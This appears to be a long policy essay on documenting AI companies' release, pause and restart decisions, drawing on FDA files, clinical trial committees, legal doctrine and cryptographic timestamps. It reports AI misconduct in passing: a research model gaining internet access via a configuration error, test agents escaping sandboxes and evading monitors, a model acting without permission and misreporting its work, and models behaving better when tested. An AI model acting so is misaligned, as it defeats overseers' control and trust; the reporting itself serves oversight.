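*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) starts from a different concern, that nobody inside an AI company may be able to stop it. Its record follows a decision through five stages, showing where the evidence came from, which objections people raised in advance and who raised them, who made the decision, whether anyone could still halt or reverse it, and how it turned out.

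Rosenbacke and colleagues ask who objected before the company acted. For a model release, this usually matters more than Brandes's question of where a reader can object later, because an earlier objection could still have prevented harm. They want the challenger to be someone whose pay and promotion do not depend on the decision going ahead, and they want the record to show whether the decision's owner accepted, overrode or ignored the challenge. They also describe how a company could defeat the purpose by logging a genuine objection after the decision, when it could no longer change anything, so the record should give each objection its own date.

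Under this scheme, an outside supervisor would read the whole record, and the public would get a summary that says who was responsible for the decision, whether anyone challenged it and what happened. Anyone who overrode a warning would be named, but only the supervisor would know who gave the warning, so that junior staff could object without fear of retaliation.

Rosenbacke and colleagues would also record many more decisions, including ones made before a release, such as which incidents staff classed as minor. A release is the last of perhaps hundreds of choices. At OpenAI, the advice of 27 June and the restart of 7 July would both have needed records.

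If the record includes the outcome, a reader who sees it first will interpret the reasons in light of it. The simplest remedy is to leave the outcome section blank at the time of the decision and add dated entries later, so that a reviewer can read the earlier sections without seeing the outcome. The proposal as a whole is untested. Rosenbacke and colleagues say the theories they draw on do not show that it will work, and three of the four disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions.

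Software engineers have a much shorter form, the architecture decision record, which the programmer Michael Nygard proposed in 2011. Each record takes a page or two and covers one significant choice in the design of a program. It sets out the context, the decision, its status and its consequences, including the unwelcome ones. Nygard had in mind developers who join a project later, find a puzzling choice and can only accept or overturn it blindly. If the team had chosen a slow database because a customer's contract required it, a newcomer who read that in the record would know not to replace it.

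When the team changes its mind, it writes a new record, marks the old one as superseded and keeps both. A company that revises a release decision could do the same, since anyone judging the original choice needs the version in force at the time. As Brandes points out, these records have no place for the authority behind a decision, its limits or a way to challenge it. A team that can revisit its own choice next week hardly needs these, but an AI company's customers and neighbours do because they have no such power.

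### Drug approval files as a working model

US law already requires a public record of one kind of high-stakes technical decision. When the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a new drug, it must publish a file that includes the reasons for the approval and any disagreements behind it. Congress added this requirement to section 355 of Title 21 of the US Code in 2007.

The file centres on a summary review, in which the FDA must set out the conclusions of every discipline that examined the drug, such as medicine, statistics and pharmacology. It must note critical issues and disagreements, both with the manufacturer and within the review team, and say how it resolved them. It must also explain why anyone did not agree with the review's conclusions. The senior officials who make the decision must either state that they agree with the summary or write a separate review explaining why they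 don't. The file names the staff who took part and consent to be named. Once a scientific review is final, neither its author nor a manager may change it.

The FDA normally has to publish the summary review within 48 hours of approval. For a drug with a new active ingredient, the rest of the file must follow within 30 days. Staff therefore write most of the file before anyone knows how patients will fare.

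AI companies could copy most of this. Separate reviews by each discipline are particularly valuable because a manager who wants to hide a dissent has to remove a whole signed document, whereas in a joint report they could just soften the wording. However, the duty applies only to approvals, so it doesn't show how to record a decision to hold something back.

### What the aducanumab file missed

Biogen's Alzheimer's drug aducanumab (sold as Aduhelm) shows where even a demanding file can fail. Biogen stopped two large trials of the drug in March 2019, after an independent analysis found that they were unlikely to succeed. It then reanalysed the data with FDA staff. None of the FDA's 11 outside advisers recommended approval in November 2020, but the agency approved the drug in June 2021.

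*The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (2022) presents what staff of the House Committees on Oversight and Reform and on Energy and Commerce found in an 18-month investigation and more than 500,000 pages of documents. In the 12 months from July 2019, FDA staff and Biogen had at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges about Aduhelm. For at least 66 of the calls and exchanges, the investigators found no official record beyond the emails that arranged them. The total number of contacts is unknown because the FDA had no clear record of its informal contacts with the company.

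Records existed for more than 40 meetings of the joint working group, but FDA staff had not archived all of them by the time of the approval. According to an FDA reviewer, Biogen had kept the notes and emailed them to the agency, so the company seeking approval wrote much of the record of its work with the regulator. Under the FDA's own guide, staff were supposed to document "substantive" calls, but the guide did not define the word.

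The gap matters most for the disagreement inside the FDA. In September 2019 one of the agency's statisticians told an internal meeting that the data were not substantial evidence that the drug worked. From about October, colleagues stopped inviting the statisticians to the working group. A year later the statisticians had two or three days to comment on a draft of the briefing document for the outside advisers, which other FDA staff and Biogen had been writing together for at least a month. The head of the FDA's neuroscience office said that he had met the statisticians' leaders to settle the dispute, but the director of the statistics division did not recall any such meeting.

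A summary review can report that statisticians disagreed and how the agency resolved the disagreement. But readers can't use it to trace a year of conversations from which one side was mostly absent, or to find out whether the disputed meeting took place.

Authorship was also unclear. In October 2020 FDA staff asked Biogen to move a paragraph that the agency had drafted for its own section of the briefing document into Biogen's section. Readers of the finished text would have taken the regulator's words for the company's. The advisers also considered only ordinary approval, but the FDA later used a faster route that accepts an indirect sign of benefit, and it had never asked them about that route. A record that cites expert advice should therefore quote the question the experts were answering.

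The missing notes do not prove that anyone behaved improperly. An internal FDA review in May 2021 found that the collaboration "exceeded the norm in some respects" but called the contacts before the application appropriate, given patients' urgent need for a treatment. According to Fortune (2022), the agency told the committees that frequent contact with companies is its job. Biogen said it stood by the integrity of its actions. Better notes might have vindicated both the FDA and Biogen. Informal notes would have been enough, according to the internal review, "even if just a bulleted email summary". An AI company could keep a similar list of contacts between the team that wants to launch a model and the team that tests it, since most of the pressure on testers is likely to be informal.

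### A complete record for a fictional release

The record below combines the ten questions with additions drawn from the other models. The company, Larkfield, and its model, Wren 3, are invented. Wren 3 writes and runs code. Ruth Calder is the chief executive, and Tom Essery leads the testers who try to get past the model's safeguards.

| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Proposal | On 26 April 2027 the product team asked to offer Wren 3 to all 9,000 paying customers from 4 May. |
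| Why it needed a decision | Release policy 4.2 allows a release if testers get harmful hacking help in less than 2% of attempts. It does not say whether the measured rate or the top of its margin of error must be below 2%. |
| What the owner had read | The safeguards report, version 4, in full. The capabilities report, version 2, summary only. A list of 11 conversations between the product team and the testers during testing. |
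| Test results | With safeguards on, testers got harmful help in 6 of 400 attempts. That is 1.5%, with a 95% range of 0.6% to 3.2%. With safeguards off, Wren 3 completed 22 of 60 hacking tasks. The previous model completed 9. |
| Decision | Release on 4 May to 140 business customers whose identity Larkfield has verified, and to nobody else. The permission ends on 2 August unless the owner renews it. |
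| Decision owner | Ruth Calder, under section 3 of the release policy. Signed at 16:10 on 30 April 2027. |
| Reasons | The measured rate meets the limit but the top of the range does not. Larkfield can trace verified customers and cut them off. It has also promised 12 of them access by 15 May, which influenced the date. |
| Probabilities | That the true rate is above 2%: 31%. That a customer uses Wren 3 in a confirmed break-in by 2 August: Calder 3%, Essery 8%. |
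| Objection | On 28 April Essery wrote that 400 attempts were too few to show a rate below 2%. He asked Calder to delay the release until his team had made 2,000 more, which would take three weeks. |
| Answer | On 29 April Calder accepted his point about the evidence and cut the release from 9,000 customers to 140. She refused to delay it for those 140. Essery still thinks they should wait. |
| Rejected alternatives | Release to everyone, because of Essery's objection. A delay for everyone, because it would break 12 promises to avoid a risk that Calder considers small. Release without the tool that runs code, because testers used it in only 1 of their 6 successes. |
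| What the decision does not establish | That Wren 3 is safe for unverified customers, in languages other than English, or against attackers who persist for more than two hours. The tests covered none of these. |
| What it depends on | Version 3.1 of the safeguards stays on, and Larkfield verifies every customer before giving access. |
| What would reverse it | One confirmed break-in, a published method of defeating the safeguards, or 40 or more successes in the 2,000 new attempts. The engineer on duty then withdraws access without asking Calder. |
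| What would allow a wider release | 27 or fewer successes in the 2,000 new attempts, followed by a new decision. |
| Whether Larkfield can undo it | In a drill on 28 April the duty engineer withdrew access in 22 minutes. Larkfield cannot take back code that customers have already obtained. |
| How to retrace it | Anyone with the test files can recount the successes and recalculate the range and the 31%. Nobody can recalculate the 3% or the 8%, which are personal judgments. |
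| How to challenge it | Staff and customers can send new evidence, or point out an error, to the board's safety committee. It replies within two working days and can suspend the release. |
| Later changes and outcome | Blank on 30 April 2027. Each later entry has its own date and author. |

The 31% is easy to check. If every rate seemed equally likely before the test, the probability that the true rate exceeds 2% equals the probability of getting 6 or fewer successes in 401 attempts when the rate is exactly 2%:

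$$\sum_{k=0}^{6}\binom{401}{k}(0.02)^k(0.98)^{401-k}\approx 0.31$$

A reviewer who thinks the starting assumption was wrong, perhaps because the previous model's safeguards had often failed, can replace it and see how much the answer changes. The threshold of 27, which comes from a similar calculation, is the largest number of successes in 2,000 attempts that keeps the whole 95% range below 2%.

The record includes several entries because a company would be tempted to leave them out. Calder admits that she read only the summary of one report and that promises to customers affected the date. If a reviewer later found those promises in the sales team's files but not in the record, every other reason she gave would look less reliable. The record also states that Essery still disagreed, alongside the part of his advice she took, so nobody can describe the decision as unanimous.

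If Calder had written only "residual risk acceptable after mitigation", she would have filled in the field for reasons but told the reader almost nothing. Because the record gives the figures 31%, 3% and 8%, a reader can see that she and Essery might have agreed about the test and still disagreed about what 140 known customers would do with the model. If a break-in followed, that alone would not show whose judgment was better, since both estimates allow for one.

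### The cost of records and how staff respond to them

A record like Larkfield's might take a few people a day to write, which is little for a launch that took months to prepare. The wider coverage that Rosenbacke and colleagues want takes longer. If a release involves 300 earlier decisions and each takes half an hour to record, one person would need 150 hours, or about four weeks. Most of those decisions could have a record closer to an architecture decision record, with a few lines on the context, the choice, the owner and any objection. A company could keep the full form for decisions that other people will rely on and could easily misread.

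Record-keeping may cause a bigger problem than the staff time it takes, because people behave differently when they know someone will inspect what they write. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 100 professionals in 21 countries who build, manage or use algorithmic systems. Fifty-eight said record-keeping had changed their organisation, and 50 of those 58 called the changes positive. One said colleagues had become more serious about documenting what was relevant.

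In Chappidi and colleagues' survey, 23 practitioners said that employees had tried to resist or evade record-keeping. One described colleagues who altered large amounts of information to meet their performance targets and changed it back after the audit. Brandes cites the survey as showing that some practitioners described colleagues falsifying records. Chappidi and colleagues are more cautious. They list falsification among the things that staff may do, and the changes made before the audit are the only concrete case of manipulation they quote.

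The survey cannot show how common such behaviour is in AI companies. Its participants came from an online recruitment platform and worked in fields such as commerce and finance, and most had five years' experience or less. They were also reporting on their own workplaces, so the survey would miss any manipulation successful enough to go unnoticed.

It does suggest one cause that a company can control. Of the participants, 47% said their organisations used records to monitor or improve staff performance, and some described workers who had become depressed or less active under what one called an "Orwellian feeling". Essery's objection would cost him money if Larkfield based his bonus on how many launches went out on time, and he would have a reason to invent objections if the bonus depended on how many he raised. Keeping decision records out of appraisals and pay removes both incentives, though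 managers who have read a record cannot forget it when deciding on promotions.

A chief executive who expects a hostile lawyer to read "31%" in court may prefer to write "low". Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that a good record protects its owner, since it can show that a decision with a bad result was reasonable when it was made. This protection depends on reviewers judging decisions that way, and an executive has little reason to trust them until they have done so a few times. In the meantime, a company can require owners to state the risk as a number. "Low" can mean almost anything, but an owner who believes the risk is 31% and writes 3% has told a specific lie that other documents may expose.

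The staff who altered their data before an audit presumably expected nobody to compare the versions from before, during and after it. An archive that keeps every dated version would make such changes visible, unless the people making them also control the archive.

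## Recording decisions to restrict, pause and resume

The FDA's file covers only drugs that the agency approved, and Larkfield's record covers a release. In both cases people then use the product, and what happens to them is evidence of whether the decision was sound. A company that pauses a model prevents most of the events that would have shown whether it was right, so a later reviewer depends more on the record.

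### Why a pause is harder to check

Nobody knows at the time of the decision whether the danger is real. The table lists later evidence that could help a reviewer find out.

| | The danger was real | The danger was not real |
|---|---|---|
| The company released the model | Break-ins, reports of misuse and logs of what the model did for customers | A long period of use without harm, which makes danger less likely but cannot rule it out |
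| The company paused the model | Tests that bring out the dangerous behaviour, or harm from a similar model elsewhere | Tests that fail to bring it out, or harmless use of a similar model elsewhere |

Only the top row provides evidence from customers' use of the model itself. Suppose an owner thinks there is a 30% chance that a model is dangerous. If released, a dangerous model would have a 60% chance of leading to a reported break-in within three months, and a model that isn't dangerous would lead to none. If the owner releases the model and no break-in is reported in three months, the chance that it is dangerous falls to about 15% (12 in 82). If the owner pauses it instead, three months without a reported break-in leave the chance at 30%, because customers cannot misuse a model they don't have.

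The delay from a pause, however, is visible from the first day. A company that paused twenty such models would see twenty delays and no break-ins, and its staff might conclude that pauses waste money, even though about six of the models would have been dangerous. An owner who pauses too readily is also protected by the lack of evidence, because customers' use will never show that the model was harmless.

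Testing can continue during a pause and is the best substitute for experience of the model in use. Before OpenAI redeployed a long-running model inside the company, it replayed a small set of cases in which the model had misbehaved, with new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. Such a replay shows how safeguards handle known problems but gives little evidence about new ones. A model may also behave better when it recognises a test, as OpenAI acknowledges in its system card for GPT-6 Astra.

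### What a pause record adds

A pause record needs the general contents of any decision record and six further items:

- the trigger, meaning the finding or event that led to the pause, and when the owner learned of it;
- the exact activities that stop and those that continue;
- the expected cost, which the owner estimates before the pause begins;
- the evidence that the company hopes to gather in the meantime;
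- the restart condition, meaning the result that would allow work to resume;
- the person who may restart it.

The restart condition is the hardest to write well. Suppose that in June 2027 someone publishes a method of defeating the safeguards on Larkfield's model Wren 3, and the duty engineer withdraws access as the release record requires. A usable condition would let Ruth Calder, the chief executive, restore access if testers who did not work on the repair succeed in no more than 27 of 2,000 new attempts with the published method, the first time they run the test. Her permission to restore access would lapse if the condition had not been met by 2 August. A vague condition such as "once the safeguards are robust" would let her restart whenever she liked.

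The limit to one run matters because safeguards can pass by luck. If the true success rate is exactly 2%, they pass about 1.9% of the time. If Larkfield runs the test ten times without improving anything and accepts any pass, the chance of at least one pass rises to about 17%. A real repair may justify another test, but the record should then list every earlier attempt.

### OpenAI's pauses in August and September

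OpenAI has paused frontier work at least twice since the Hugging Face breach. Much of the work it stopped was reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earned good scores. The main accounts of the first pause are OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) and *Path to Astra*. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* covers the second and quotes a post that OpenAI published on 23 October.

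| Item | August pause | September pause |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The Hugging Face breach and early evidence that Astra might be Critical | A research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access |
| What stopped | RL training of the latest models intended for deployment, for two weeks, and the largest planned run for longer | Training and evaluation of the most capable models, and their use inside the company |
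| What continued | Smaller training runs and evaluations | Tests in which AI agents tried to escape |
| Cost | "Great cost and delays", with monitoring at about 20% of the computing it covers | A competitive cost, without a figure |
| Evidence sought | Model behaviour, working safeguards and more evidence of alignment | Whether agents could still get out |
| Basis for restarting | New safety and security requirements in place | Tests, repairs, and better monitoring and shutdown systems |
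| Who restarted it | "We" | The company |

The "August pause" was several overlapping stops. Immediately after the breach, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then decided separately about each kind of work. Many Astra jobs were still on hold on 18 August, and the company was moving safety and alignment work to new environments first. A record containing only "training paused" would omit these decisions.

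OpenAI's accounts of what triggered the pause also differ in emphasis. The August post gives two causes, while *Path to Astra* describes a two-week pause to harden the training infrastructure after the breach. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically" (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*).

Neither post gives a start date for the pause. The 18 August post describes the two weeks in the past tense. If they were over by then, the pause began no later than 4 August, a few days before OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. In that case, the conclusion could not have prompted the two-week pause, though it could still explain why the largest run stayed on hold.

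Before restarting its largest run on 28 August, OpenAI said it would use smaller training runs and evaluations to assess the model's behaviour, validate safeguards and gather evidence of alignment. On 1 September it explained that the new requirements for the training environment were in place, though it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. *Path to Astra* reports encouraging alignment results. In simulated hacking tests without production safeguards, an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to attack the surrounding systems 56% of the time, and Astra never did. But the post doesn't connect these results with the restart, or report what the smaller runs showed about the later versions of Astra that the large run would train. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether OpenAI restarted the run because the evidence met a standard set in advance or because it had come to consider a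 safer training environment sufficient.

OpenAI also did not publish a total cost for the pause. Forlini reports experts' estimates of $4 million to $15 million for the computing that OpenAI used to investigate the breach, but that expense is separate from the cost of the pause.

The September pause shows more clearly what a company can learn while work is stopped. OpenAI set teams of AI agents to attack its strengthened environments, and The Tribune quotes its finding that the agents escaped their sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. This is the evidence in the bottom left cell of the first table, since tests showed that the danger was real without another accident. OpenAI added that it had found no internet route that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors.

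The tests also had a benefit outside the company. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the agents found a security flaw in Brotli, a widely used compression tool. Brotli's developers had fixed the cause in February without knowing it was a security problem, but they did not release the fix until later.

Training resumed on 1 October, 22 days before OpenAI published *Securing our frontier model training environment*, so outsiders learned the technical grounds for the restart after it had happened. In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research had found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from the monitors. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI told the two organisations it had repaired all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards,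 but that they had not verified the repairs. A restart record should state which repairs have been independently checked.

One restriction remained after the pause ended. OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access, and will continue to do so until improved safeguards "justify broader internet access", according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. The company did not explain what those improvements would be, and on 18 November it still described training offline as the responsible approach. OpenAI may not yet know what evidence would be enough, which is a fair reason to leave the condition open. In that case, the record could include when the restriction will be reviewed and by whom, so that it doesn't lapse unnoticed or continue out of habit.

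### Carrying on after a warning

An owner who hears a warning and continues the work has made a decision, even if nobody calls it one. This decision is the least likely of those in this section to be recorded, because the work goes on as before. The obvious example is 27 June, when OpenAI's on-call staff advised that they saw no need to stop a test run.

OpenAI's 30-minute rule for the most severe alerts could improve this. When responders judge an alert to be false, they decide to let the run continue, and a short entry recording the alert, who judged it, when and on what evidence would be enough. If the run continues after half an hour without a firm answer, the entry should be longer, because somebody has departed from the rule. The guidelines that OpenAI published in September go further. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, a priority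 alert should page the person on call and pause the run automatically. People then have to decide to restart the run, and they are much less likely to do that without noticing that they have made a decision.

A company can also slow development while continuing some of the work. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI said in August it would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards. Some work on Astra continued, and a report on the website of the Office of Rep. Lieu, a member of Congress from California, quotes the company as saying that it had put monitoring on every use of Astra as an agent, including training and evaluation. A record of that choice would list the jobs that went ahead and explain why monitoring was enough for them. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration of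 its plan, which gives some outside evidence of the delay. Whatever the government received is a second record, held outside the company.

By 28 September OpenAI had concluded that structured safety documentation "should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". Under this requirement, the company would have to document a decision to continue training even when nobody had raised a concern. OpenAI resumed frontier RL training three days later, and anyone reviewing that restart should ask for its safety documentation.

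### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra

A restricted release gives some of the evidence a full release would, but from a selected group. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September but limited its most advanced cybersecurity features to a small group of testers. Other defenders were to get access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

*Path to Astra* gives a fair amount of information about what the company knew. Astra had broken out of a hardened browser in an expert-led test, and had found and used two previously unknown flaws during another evaluation. It refused 91.5% of requests in tests that tried to trick it into giving disallowed hacking help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other safeguards would have to catch the remaining 8.5%. The company also admitted that its checks would sometimes slow or stop customers' legitimate work.

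The post does not give a result that would justify wider access, and experience with the testers may not provide one either. Testers whom OpenAI chose for defensive work can show whether the features are useful, but their good behaviour is weak evidence about what an attacker would do. When a company restricts access, it should therefore record what it hopes to learn from the permitted users and which questions they cannot answer.

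On 28 September, the day before its annual developer conference, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the next version of GPT-6 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, gave the reasons in a Wall Street Journal interview, which Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. The new model was less honest with users about what it had done than GPT-6 Astra, and it more often went ahead with tasks without asking permission, at times using outside tools even when that might be unsafe. OpenAI said that GPT-6.1 Astra was not among the models in the September pause.

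Jain's explanation identifies an official, a comparison and two specific faults, which is more than OpenAI's public accounts of its restarts provide. She also said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to The Citizen's *OpenAI halts GPT‑6.1 Astra launch over safety flaws*. A reviewer would still want to know what the bar was, who set it and when. The cancellation followed a rule if staff had set the bar before the tests, but it was a judgment if they settled on it after seeing the results. That judgment may have been equally sound, but it needs different reasons.

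Later descriptions of the decision vary. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI scrapped the release because the model did not meet safety standards. Mowshowitz recounts that Sam Altman, the chief executive, treated it on television as an ordinary product decision about a model that would not have been good for users. By 18 November OpenAI was citing GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of "holding back" models when it needs more time to meet its standards.

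Saying that a model was held back, rather than that its release was scrapped, implies that it may be released later. Both descriptions could be accurate, because OpenAI hopes to train future GPT-6 models from the same base model. The record should therefore identify the exact version that OpenAI cancelled and state what evidence is required to release a successor built on the same base. It should also keep the original test results with the decision. The Citizen attributes some British government tests of GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.1 Astra, so a reviewer who relied on the article would add a result about the wrong model to the information set.

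### Anthropic's pauses

Anthropic announced on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks. An RL environment is a set of tasks and tools in which a model trains. How much training stopped depended on which environments Anthropic classified as higher-risk. The record should include the list used at the time of the decision, along with the environments that narrowly missed being classified as higher-risk, because a reviewer would most want to question those.

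Anthropic later decided to delay pretraining, the early stage in which a model learns from a very large body of text, by six weeks for new advanced models. It told TechCrunch that it made this decision independently of any safety incident. A pause record would have to state what did trigger the delay. It would also have to say whether the six weeks were a fixed period or an estimate of how long some piece of work would take, because work under a fixed delay can resume without any new evidence.

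How far a pause sets a developer back depends partly on what its rivals do. OpenAI says it paused without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards, and that this put it at a competitive disadvantage. An owner who expects rivals to carry on should record that expectation and its source, because the estimated setback depends on it and a reviewer can later check whether it was right.

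### What clinical trials do

Medicine has long used data monitoring committees to recommend whether a clinical trial should continue, change or stop. Each committee is a small group of doctors and statisticians who are independent of the company paying for the trial. As results accumulate, the committee sees how patients on the drug compare with patients on a placebo, while the company, the treating doctors and the patients do not.

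The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested drugs that doctors already prescribed to prevent fatal heart rhythms. In 1989 its committee recommended ending the tests of two of them early. In the published report, 56 of the 730 patients taking those drugs had died, compared with 22 of the 725 taking a placebo. The placebo group showed what happened to similar patients without the drugs, so others could check the committee's decision using evidence the trial had already collected, but an AI company that pauses a model has no such comparison group.

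Committees usually use stopping rules that the trial's designers set in advance, because repeated testing raises the chance of a false result. Larkfield should limit its retests for the same reason. If statisticians test a useless drug five times as data accumulate, each time accepting a 5% risk of a false result, the chance of at least one false result is about 14%. A common scheme for five tests requires the first to show a result that chance would produce only about once in 200,000 trials, then relaxes the threshold to about once in 24 by the last.

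A rule set in advance can still be a poor one. Under the rule that ended Biogen's aducanumab trials, statisticians pooled the two trials, although their results were diverging, and used data only up to December 2018. When Biogen added the later data, one trial appeared to show a benefit and the other did not. Setting the rule in advance prevented anyone from choosing a convenient threshold after seeing the results, but it did not make the rule's assumptions correct. A pause record should state such assumptions so that a reviewer can test them separately.

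The committees also keep two sets of minutes. Company staff may attend the open part of a meeting, but the committee discusses the comparative results in a closed part and withholds those minutes from the company until the trial ends. The FDA can then ask for them. A reviewer gets an account that the committee wrote before anyone knew the final result and that the company could not edit.

An AI company could give a few outsiders the same role, letting them see test results during a pause and apply a restart condition. The company would need to choose a date for releasing the closed minutes, perhaps a year after the restart, because AI development, unlike a trial, has no natural end. Trials hide interim results mainly because doctors and patients who saw them might change their behaviour and spoil the comparison, whereas an AI company would mostly be protecting security details and commercial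 secrets. Those concerns may justify redacting some passages, but not withholding the committee's reasons.

Agreeing on what to measure would be harder. A trial committee can apply its stopping rule because everyone agrees on how to count deaths. Around the start of December, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed what would amount to a stopping rule for the whole AI industry: companies should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to cross a set capability threshold. OpenAI wants to base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI also calculates its published values with internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them.

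## Proving when a record was made and that it has not been changed

If OpenAI's staff set the standard GPT-6.1 Astra had to meet before they tested it, a document from that time could prove that they did. But a document written after the tests and backdated could look the same. A reviewer therefore needs proof of a record's date that does not depend on the word of the people who made the decision.

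### Reasons given at the time and reasons added later

American courts often have to judge a government agency's decision after the agency has thought of better reasons for it. The rule they apply comes from *SEC v. Chenery*, a 1943 Supreme Court case. Managers of a holding company had bought its preferred shares during a reorganisation, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) refused to let them exchange those shares on the same terms as other owners. The SEC based its refusal on principles of fairness that it believed courts had already established.

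The Court found that those principles did not support the order. The SEC's lawyers offered other grounds, but the Court would not uphold the order on any the SEC had not used itself. To rely on other reasons, the SEC had to make a new decision. It reconsidered the matter and reached the same result for reasons of its own, and the Supreme Court upheld that second order in 1947.

The Supreme Court's *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of Univ. of Cal* (2020) shows how fine the line between an old reason and a new one can be. In September 2017 Elaine Duke, the acting head of the department, ended DACA, a programme that protected about 700,000 people who had come to the United States as children from deportation and let them work. Her reason was that the programme was illegal. A lower court found this explanation inadequate and invited a fuller one. In June 2018 Duke's successor, Kirstjen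 Nielsen, left the decision in place and gave three reasons for it:

- DACA was illegal. This was Duke's own reason, so Nielsen was free to elaborate on it.
- DACA was at least legally doubtful, and ending it would avoid lawsuits. The Court treated this as new, because an agency may choose to do nothing about a doubt, whereas illegality presumably requires it to act.
- Ending DACA was good policy, partly because it would send a message that the government enforces immigration law. Duke's memo had not mentioned policy at all.

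The Court refused to consider the two new reasons. It judged the decision on Duke's memo alone and rejected it, partly because she had not considered withdrawing the programme's benefits while continuing to protect people from deportation.

The Court defended the rule on three grounds. People can respond to a decision in time only if they know the reasons for it, the public can trust that the reasons were not given just because they help in court, and judges do not have to review reasons that keep changing. According to the Federalist Society, Justice Brett Kavanaugh thought the rule restricted only what an agency's lawyers could argue, not what its officials could explain, so he would have accepted Nielsen's memo as a reasonable explanation. The majority replied that the rule covers late explanations from officials as well as lawyers, because the problem is their timing.

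The rule does not bind companies. Stack (2007) points out in *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery* that it applies only to agencies, and that courts regularly uphold laws for reasons Congress never gave. A reviewer of a company can still use the distinction to sort the evidence. Suppose that Ruth Calder, who released Larkfield's model Wren 3 to 140 verified customers, later explains how the company traces those customers. She would be elaborating on a reason already in her record. If she says that a rival was about to release a similar model, that reason is new. It may be true, but the reviewer should treat it as evidence from the day she gave it.

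Nobody disputed that the two DACA memos were written nine months apart, but a company that keeps its own files may have only its word as evidence of when it wrote a memo.

### How hashes reveal a change

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file. A common method, SHA-256, produces a 64-character hash from a file of any size. The same file always gives the same hash, and a tiny change gives a completely different one. The hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody has publicly shown two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, so anyone who noted a file's hash in April can check in December whether they have the same file.

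The check is strict enough to cause false alarms. Saving a memo in a newer file format changes its hash even if the words stay the same. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) deals with this by having software put every record into one fixed form before hashing it. For a memo or minutes, keeping the original file unchanged is simpler.

When entries are chained, the computer calculates each hash from the new entry and the previous entry's hash, so each hash depends on everything before it. This example uses simple arithmetic in place of SHA-256. Each step multiplies the previous hash by 37, adds the number in the new entry and keeps the last three digits. The chain starts from 123. The three entries come from Larkfield, where Tom Essery leads the testers.

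| Entry | Number | Original fingerprint | Fingerprint if 6 becomes 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Testers got harmful help 6 times | 6 | 557 | 555 |
| 2. Essery asks for a delay of 21 days | 21 | 630 | 556 |
| 3. Calder releases to 140 customers | 140 | 450 | 712 |

For entry 1, 37 × 123 + 6 is 4,557, so the fingerprint is 557. Suppose that after a break-in someone changes the 6 to a 4 to make the tests look better. If they change nothing else, a reviewer who recalculates the first fingerprint gets 555 where the file has 557. If they replace that fingerprint too, the check fails at entry 2, because its fingerprint, 630, was calculated from 557.

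They could instead replace all three fingerprints, so that the chain ends in 712. A reviewer who had only the file would then find nothing wrong, because the entries and fingerprints would match. The reviewer could detect the edit only if someone outside Larkfield had kept the original last fingerprint, 450. Comparing the end of the chain with that number would reveal a change to any of the three entries. It would also reveal the removal of entry 3, since the chain would then end in 630.

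The toy method is easy to cheat because 1,006 successes would also give 557. With SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find a different record that gives the same result.

### Dating a record that stays confidential

An outside copy of a hash proves a date only if the person holding it can show when they received it. A timestamping service provides that evidence by adding the time to a hash the company sends, signing the two together and returning them. The service never sees the record. Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta described cryptographic timestamps in 1991, and a 2001 internet standard, RFC 3161, defines how to request and issue them.

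A timestamp shows that a record existed by a certain time. As Brömme notes, it does not show exactly when the record was created. A company can get an April timestamp for a memo it wrote in March, but not for one it writes in June, unless the timestamping service falsifies the date.

A writer can show that a record is no older than it claims to be by including something that nobody could have known earlier. If Calder's decision contains the timestamp on Essery's objection, she must have finished the decision after he filed the objection. The decision's own timestamp shows the latest time she could have finished it.

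A dishonest service could still backdate a stamp. To prevent this, Haber and Stornetta proposed linking all customers' stamps in one chain. In 1995, Surety, a company they founded, began printing a hash from its chain in *The New York Times* every week. Anyone who wanted to backdate a record to before one of those issues would have to alter the copies of the newspaper in libraries.

An AI company can likewise publish the hash of a decision record on the day of the decision and keep the record confidential. A court that obtains the record two years later can hash it and compare the result with the published hash. But if the record is short, an outsider could guess its contents by hashing "released" and "paused" to see which matches. Adding a long random number to the record before hashing it prevents this. The company also has to keep the record, because nobody can recover it from the hash.

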